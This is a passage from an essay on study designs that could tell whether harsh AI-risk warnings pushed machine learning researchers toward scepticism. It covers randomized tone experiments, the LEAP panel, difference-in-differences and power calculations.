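Sandle reported in November that more than half of the researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier development, which is the only survey figure for researchers from after the post. That result doesn't suggest that researchers reacted against the alarm. But nobody appears to have asked the same researchers the same question in August, so the majority may have existed before Coxon resigned, and may even have been larger then.

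## Studies that could tell reaction from divergence that would have happened anyway

Surveys from before and after the campaigns of 2023 show how researchers' views changed, but not how they would have changed without the campaigns. Better studies could estimate this, though each kind has a serious weakness.

### The effect of outreach

The effect of outreach on a researcher is the view she holds after it, minus the view she would have held at the same time without it. Suppose she put the risk of catastrophe at 5% in 2022 and, after hearing many warnings, at 4% in 2024. The warnings could have had a larger effect than this one-point drop, in either direction. If GPT-4 alone would have raised her estimate to 9%, the warnings lowered it by five points. If her estimate would otherwise have fallen to 2%, they raised it by two.

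Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the warnings, so a study has to estimate the unobserved view from other people's views or from her own earlier ones.

The effect of an accusatory warning can be measured against no warning or against a calmer one. Suppose an accusatory essay raises its readers' estimates of the risk by one point on average, and a calm essay with the same argument raises them by four. The accusatory essay is three points less persuasive, but its readers still end up more worried than if they had read nothing. Reactive polarization requires the accusatory essay to leave people less worried than no essay would. People who complain that alarmism backfired seldom say which comparison they mean.

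An average can also hide divergence, the effect that matters most here. If an essay raises half of its readers' estimates by five points and lowers the other half's by five, its average effect is zero, but it has moved the two halves ten points further apart. A study of the split therefore has to compare the spread of the answers as well as their averages.

Sceptical researchers pose a further problem, because their estimates have little room to fall. Kestin and Soares had their Harvard audience choose among seven ranges, the lowest being "under 5%". Someone who went from 4% to 1% during the talk would have given the same answer twice. A researcher who already says zero can't go lower on any scale. But Kestin and Soares also asked how confident people were, from "pure guess" to "firm, unchangeable view". A question like that could show that a sceptic's position had hardened even if their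 number stayed the same. A study of backlash needs such a question, along with fine distinctions at the low end of the probability scale.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the split make different predictions about when views should change, whose views should change, and what would undo the change.

| Explanation | When views should move | Who should move | What should reverse the movement |
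|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and moral pressure | Soon after a harsh warning, but not after a mild one | Researchers who met the harsh warning, whatever their job | The same argument, made calmly by someone they trust |
| Money and careers | After a change of job, pay or shareholding | People whose income depends on AI | Losing that income or selling the shares |
| Attachment to open source | When somebody proposes restricting open weights | People who release open models or rely on them | A credible promise to leave open release alone |
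| Scientific training | After experiments, but not after essays | People who distrust arguments that nobody has tested | Failed attempts to repeat the experiments |
| Timelines | After a leap or a stall in what AI can do | People whose expected dates change | Evidence that progress has gone the other way |
| Disagreement over the arguments | After evidence about a particular premise | People for whom that premise is a crux | Evidence against the same premise |
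| Sorting | When people change jobs | Nobody, although group averages move | People moving back |

Timing is the least useful of these clues for 2023, because GPT-4, the best-known warnings and the arguments over regulation and open weights came close together. Five of the seven explanations therefore predict some shift in views at about the same time. They differ more over whose views should have shifted. A researcher with no shares, no open models and unchanged timelines who became more sceptical after a harsh warning would be a good example of a reaction to outreach. The same shift would be hard to interpret in a researcher who had shares, open models and changed timelines.

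Reversals are even better evidence, because an investigator can sometimes produce one. If a researcher became sceptical out of irritation, a calm conversation with a respected colleague should move her back at least part of the way. If it doesn't, she may have had doubts before she was irritated, or she may have since found other reasons for them.

### An experiment on tone and messenger

The most direct test is to give researchers the same argument in different forms and let chance decide who gets which. Chance makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including their salaries, timelines and earlier experience of campaigners. A good version would go like this:

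1. Researchers give their risk estimate, their confidence in it, and their trust in various people and organisations.
2. A computer randomly assigns each of them to one of five groups. Four groups read the same argument for catastrophic risk, in either a calm or an accusatory tone, signed by either a machine learning professor or a campaigner. The fifth reads nothing about AI risk.
3. Everyone answers the first questions again, and the investigators offer further reading and record who opens it.
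4. Everyone answers once more six months later.

The later follow-up matters because annoyance may fade faster or slower than the effect of an argument. Field's experiment, in which four short texts produced only small and inconclusive shifts, had no follow-up. It also had no group without a message. The baseline group read an article about malicious uses of AI, which could itself have made readers more worried or more irritated.

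Changing only the tone is harder than it looks. "This work deserves more attention" and "this work must stop" also differ in what they ask for, so a reader may reject the second for its policy rather than its tone. Both versions should make the same factual claims and the same request, and differ only in whether they accuse the reader of endangering people. The investigators could check this by asking a separate group to list the claims in each version. They would also need a real professor and a real campaigner willing to sign both versions.

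Researchers are willing to take part in experiments of this kind. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes one that was part of a survey of AI researchers and the public. Respondents imagined that they worked at a company and believed its largest AI model had developed subjective experience. Each read one of three versions of the scenario (with safeguards, without safeguards, or a control) and then said whether they would support the project.

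The harder problem is finding enough researchers. Investigators commonly aim for 80% power, meaning that a study would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. With two equal groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally called small, requires 15.7 / 0.04, or about 392 people per group. If one researcher in ten replies, the investigators have to send about 7,800 invitations.

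Field had about 22 people per text. By the same formula, simply comparing two groups' final answers would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.84 standard deviations or more. On his question about whether catastrophic risks are overstated, that is a whole step on the five-point scale, as if every reader of one text had moved from "neutral" to "disagree" and no reader of the other had moved. An effect of 0.2 is about a quarter of a step. Because Field also asked the questions before the reading, an analysis that adjusted for people's first answers could detect smaller differences. If first and final answers had a correlation of 0.8, the detectable difference would fall to about 0.5 standard deviations, which is still a lot to expect from a few minutes of reading.

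The five-group design needs fewer people because the same answers can be used in several comparisons. With 196 people in each of the four reading groups, 392 read a calm text and 392 an accusatory one, whoever signed it. Of the same 784 people, 392 read a text signed by the professor and 392 one signed by the campaigner. The group without a message has another 392, for a total of 1,176. In Field's experiment 22% of the respondents dropped out before the final questions, so it would be sensible to start with about 1,500. At a 10% response rate, that would take 15,000 invitations, fewer than the 20,000 or so that Grace and colleagues sent for the AI Impacts survey in 2023.

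Studies of the general public can be far larger. In August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) recruited 12,988 people from an online platform to compare human and AI persuasion. Some watched a nonpolitical video, which is a better baseline than an article on a related danger. Recruiting that many machine learning researchers at a 10% response rate would take about 130,000 invitations, more than the UCL team sent for its survey of nearly 100,000 authors. Messages can also fail to reach participants. In this study, a technical fault replaced one of the campaign videos with a blank page, and the team had to count the affected participants as part of the baseline group.

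If an experiment found that tone made no difference, a critic could object that ten minutes is too short to change anyone's mind about anything. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on the public that mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. An extra group read a packet of articles called "Doomsday", about severe and large-scale dangers, to check that a single reading session could produce a detectable change at all. An experiment on tone needs a similar check, perhaps a text reporting a striking new result that ought to move most readers.

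Dropping out can also be evidence of a reaction. If 30% of the people who get the accusatory text stop reading, compared with 15% of those who get the calm one, the accusation has driven some people away, whatever the remaining readers say. An analysis limited to those who finished would miss this and might even find the accusatory text more persuasive, because the people it annoyed had left.

The main weakness of such an experiment is that it would measure the effect of one more message on people who have already heard hundreds. Even the control group, which reads nothing, has lived through the pause letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Researchers who were going to take offence may have done so in 2023, and one polite or rude page would hardly affect them now. Doctoral students in their first month would come closest to lacking that history. A clear result would show that tone *can* turn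 researchers away, which would make the outreach explanation more plausible, but it couldn't show how many had been turned away.

### Following the same people

A panel study asks the same people the same questions repeatedly, so people entering or leaving the field can't be mistaken for people changing their minds. It also needs far fewer participants to detect a change. If most participants stay close to their earlier answers, with a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers, about 79 people are enough to detect an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations. With a fresh sample each time, as in the main results of the AI Impacts surveys, a study would need 392 people on each occasion.

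The best panel now running, the Forecasting Research Institute's, has 76 computer scientists, just short of those 79. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which started in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years. Its 339 experts answer five or six forecasting questions a month, explain their answers in writing, and get $2,000 for a full year. The panel was still running in the summer of 2026, when its tenth survey wave covered AI's benefits, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

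LEAP started too late to show what anyone thought before 2023, but it happened to ask about catastrophe before two relevant events in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the wave with that question ran from 19 May to 10 June. Frontier company employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Coxon's post came three months after the wave. Asking the same question again would show which experts had changed their estimates since June. Murphy and colleagues already plan to repeat many of their questions.

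The question also helps by asking separately about slow and rapid AI progress. Someone who only came to expect rapid progress sooner would have little reason to change either answer. If computer scientists' estimates for the rapid case fell after September, a reaction against the warnings would explain the drop better than a change in timelines would. Their written reasons might help confirm this, though few people would write that they lowered a forecast out of annoyance.

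LEAP can also be used to measure whether experts are moving apart. On many questions, experts give a range as well as a central forecast, which lets Murphy and colleagues separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, disagreement accounted for 51% of the total variation. That share should grow if experts are splitting into camps and shrink if they are all just becoming less sure.

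Self-selection is a bigger problem. Of 719 people invited as computer scientists, only 61 took part, or about 8%. The count of 76 includes people first invited under another heading. Of all the experts who responded to the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues defined such ties broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. When they gave these respondents less weight to match the invitation list, the overall forecasts hardly changed.

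The outreach explanation depends most on researchers who came to resent effective altruism, and they might well have ignored an invitation to a panel that Open Philanthropy helps to fund. Reweighting the sample toward the unaffiliated researchers who did join can't make up for the missing ones if those who joined never minded effective altruism.

Participants also drop out. The number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. By the eighth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters to their answers from nine months earlier, out of 399 who had completed at least one of the first three surveys. Those who stay may also become unusual, since few other researchers spend most of an hour each month writing down what they expect from AI, or compare their forecasts with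 everyone else's.

Even a perfect panel would show only who changed their views and when, not why. Coxon's warning, new models and mathematical breakthroughs all came in the autumn of 2026, and every panel member lived through them. It would help to ask members which warnings they had read and what they thought of the people who wrote them. Murphy and colleagues also plan to experiment with the wording of questions. If they randomly gave half of the 339 experts a calm text and half an accusatory one, they could detect a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, or a smaller one if they adjusted for earlier answers.

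A few older records could supply data from the missing years. Vael Gates's interviews with 97 researchers predate ChatGPT and the campaigns of 2023, and they cover people's reasons as well as their conclusions. AI Impacts invited everyone who had answered its 2016 survey to answer again in 2022, and Murphy and colleagues report that its team matched the new answers to the old ones. Questioning either group again would show how the same people's views had changed since before the best-known warnings. However, half of Gates's interviewees said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, so it may account for some of the change in theirs.

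### Comparing more and less exposed researchers

If investigators can't assign warnings at random, they can look for researchers who happened to encounter more of them than others did. They can then use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group's views changed, so the groups don't need to have started with the same views.

Suppose that surveys in 2022 and 2024 asked whether catastrophic risk deserves priority now. The more exposed researchers work on language models and heard warnings constantly. The less exposed ones work on computer vision for factories and heard few. These numbers are invented:

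| Share who say yes | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed researchers | 40% | 38% | −2 points |
| Less exposed researchers | 30% | 36% | +6 points |

The less exposed group rose by six points, presumably because AI had improved. With the same rise, the more exposed group would have reached 46%, but it reached only 38%. The estimated effect of the extra warnings is therefore minus eight points, assuming that both groups would otherwise have risen equally. Looking only at the more exposed group would make the warnings appear to have had very little effect.

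That calculation assumes that without the extra warnings, both groups would have changed by the same amount. This is called the parallel trends assumption, and it is doubtful here because people who work on language models saw the progress most closely. Without the extra warnings, their figure might have risen by ten points, in which case the effect was minus twelve points. They are also more likely to have received shares in an AI company since 2022. If the shares alone lowered the group's figure by eight points, the extra warnings had no effect.

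Earlier surveys can partly test the assumption. It would be more plausible if the two groups had moved in step from 2016 to 2022 and separated only afterwards. If the gap had already been closing by eight points every two years, the method would wrongly count that trend as an effect of the warnings. But even if the groups had moved in parallel for years, something else, such as a share offer, could have affected one of them in the same year as the warnings.

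In LEAP's data, the choice of comparison group could reverse a study's conclusion. When LEAP repeated its question about how important AI will be by 2040 after nine months, the average rose by 0.20 points among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. The experts' average therefore rose 0.13 points more than the public's but 0.19 less than the superforecasters'. If something had happened only to the experts in those nine months, an investigator who used the public to estimate what would have happened otherwise could conclude that it raised the experts' estimates, while one who used the superforecasters could conclude that it lowered them.

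Such comparisons also need large samples, because chance affects all four percentages in the table. To detect an eight-point effect with 80% power, investigators would need about 1,120 people in each cell, or about 4,500 answers in total from fresh samples. The AI Impacts survey had only 738 respondents in 2022.

The method also requires that the less exposed group heard fewer of the warnings. Such a group was hard to find in the spring of 2023, when the warnings were on front pages, and nearly impossible to find after Coxon's post in September 2026. If both groups heard nearly the same warnings, the method would find little difference between them even if the warnings had changed everyone's mind.

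Smaller events are more promising. The organisers of a talk like the one at Harvard, but for machine learning researchers, could choose the audience by lottery if more people applied than the room could hold, and then survey everyone who applied. Because chance would decide who heard the talk, investigators would not have to assume parallel trends. They should also follow up with people who leave early. At Harvard, 40 of the 129 people who answered the first survey have no matching answers from the second, and the most irritated listeners may have been among them.

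### Reading what researchers wrote at the time

Dated public writing is sometimes the only record of what a researcher thought before an event. Memory is a poor substitute, because someone who is sceptical now may sincerely remember always having been sceptical, or remember their doubts starting when they lost patience with the campaigners.

Investigators should choose the researchers they will study before reading anything about their later views. They might take everyone who both published at NeurIPS and wrote publicly about AI risk between 2018 and 2022. They would gather what these people wrote before and after an event such as the pause letter, remove names and dates, and have readers rate each piece without knowing whether it was written before or after the event. The readers should rate the author's view of the danger separately from any hostility towards people who warn of it, since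 one can change without the other.

Repeating the analysis for dates on which nothing notable happened would show how much people's statements vary anyway. If authors seem to become more sceptical as often after a randomly chosen date in 2021 as after the pause letter, there is no reason to attribute the change to the letter.

This method is good at exposing false claims about the order of events, such as the claim that the pause letter made Andrew Ng a sceptic. It is much worse at separating causes that arrived close together. GPT-4 was released only eight days before the letter, and hardly anyone publishes their views on human extinction twice in that time.

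The main weakness of the public record is that people write when they have a reason to. Suppose 100 researchers have always been sceptical. In the year before a campaign, two of them say so in public, and in the year after it, twenty do. A reader of the public record would see scepticism increase tenfold although nobody had changed their mind. Comparing each author only with their own earlier writing avoids this error, but it leaves only the two who had spoken before, and people who give an opinion on a subject before it becomes famous are probably unusual. Someone's public statements may also change because they have a new employer or because their colleagues now tolerate different views.

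### Why shares of blame can be meaningless

Even good studies could divide researchers' scepticism among its causes, with perhaps 30% due to outreach and 25% to money, only if the effects of those causes add up. Suppose an accusatory campaign lowers everyone's risk estimate by four points, and attachment to open source lowers it by six whether or not there was a campaign. The estimate of a researcher subject to both influences is then ten points lower, and it is fair to attribute 40% of that drop to the campaign and 60% to the attachment.

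But the campaign might anger only people who are attached to open source, because they are the ones it accuses of recklessness. Perhaps the attachment has no effect on their estimates until somebody attacks it. The changes would then look like this:

| Change in risk estimate | No accusatory campaign | Accusatory campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Not attached to open source | 0 | 0 |
| Attached to open source | 0 | −10 points |

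The ten-point fall is a joint effect of the campaign and the attachment, since it disappears if either is removed. By that test, each cause is responsible for the whole fall, and the shares add up to 200%. Giving each cause half would be a convention that no experiment could show to be right or wrong.

The average effect of the campaign would also depend on who heard it. It would lower the average estimate by two points in a department where 20% of researchers are attached to open source, and by eight points in one where 80% are. Two careful studies could therefore find different effects and both be correct about the people they studied.

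One cause can also work through another. If a talk persuades a student that AI is dangerous and she leaves her university for a safety institute, her move widens the gap between the two places through sorting. But she would not have moved without the talk, so it would be a mistake to attribute the wider gap to outreach or sorting alone.

Experiments can detect combinations like these if the investigators plan for them. They would measure attachment to open source before participants read anything, since the text might alter it, and then test whether the accusatory version has a larger effect on attached researchers than on others. If half of the participants are attached, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two effects requires about 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in total, four times as many as a simple comparison of tone. Because investigators can't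 assign attachment at random, a difference might be due to something that goes with it, such as working for a company that gives its models away.

The result would still be more useful to someone planning a campaign than an estimate that outreach caused, say, 30% of the split. If they learn that a particular accusation makes open-source developers more sceptical and has no effect on anyone else, they can drop it or make the case to those developers in another way.
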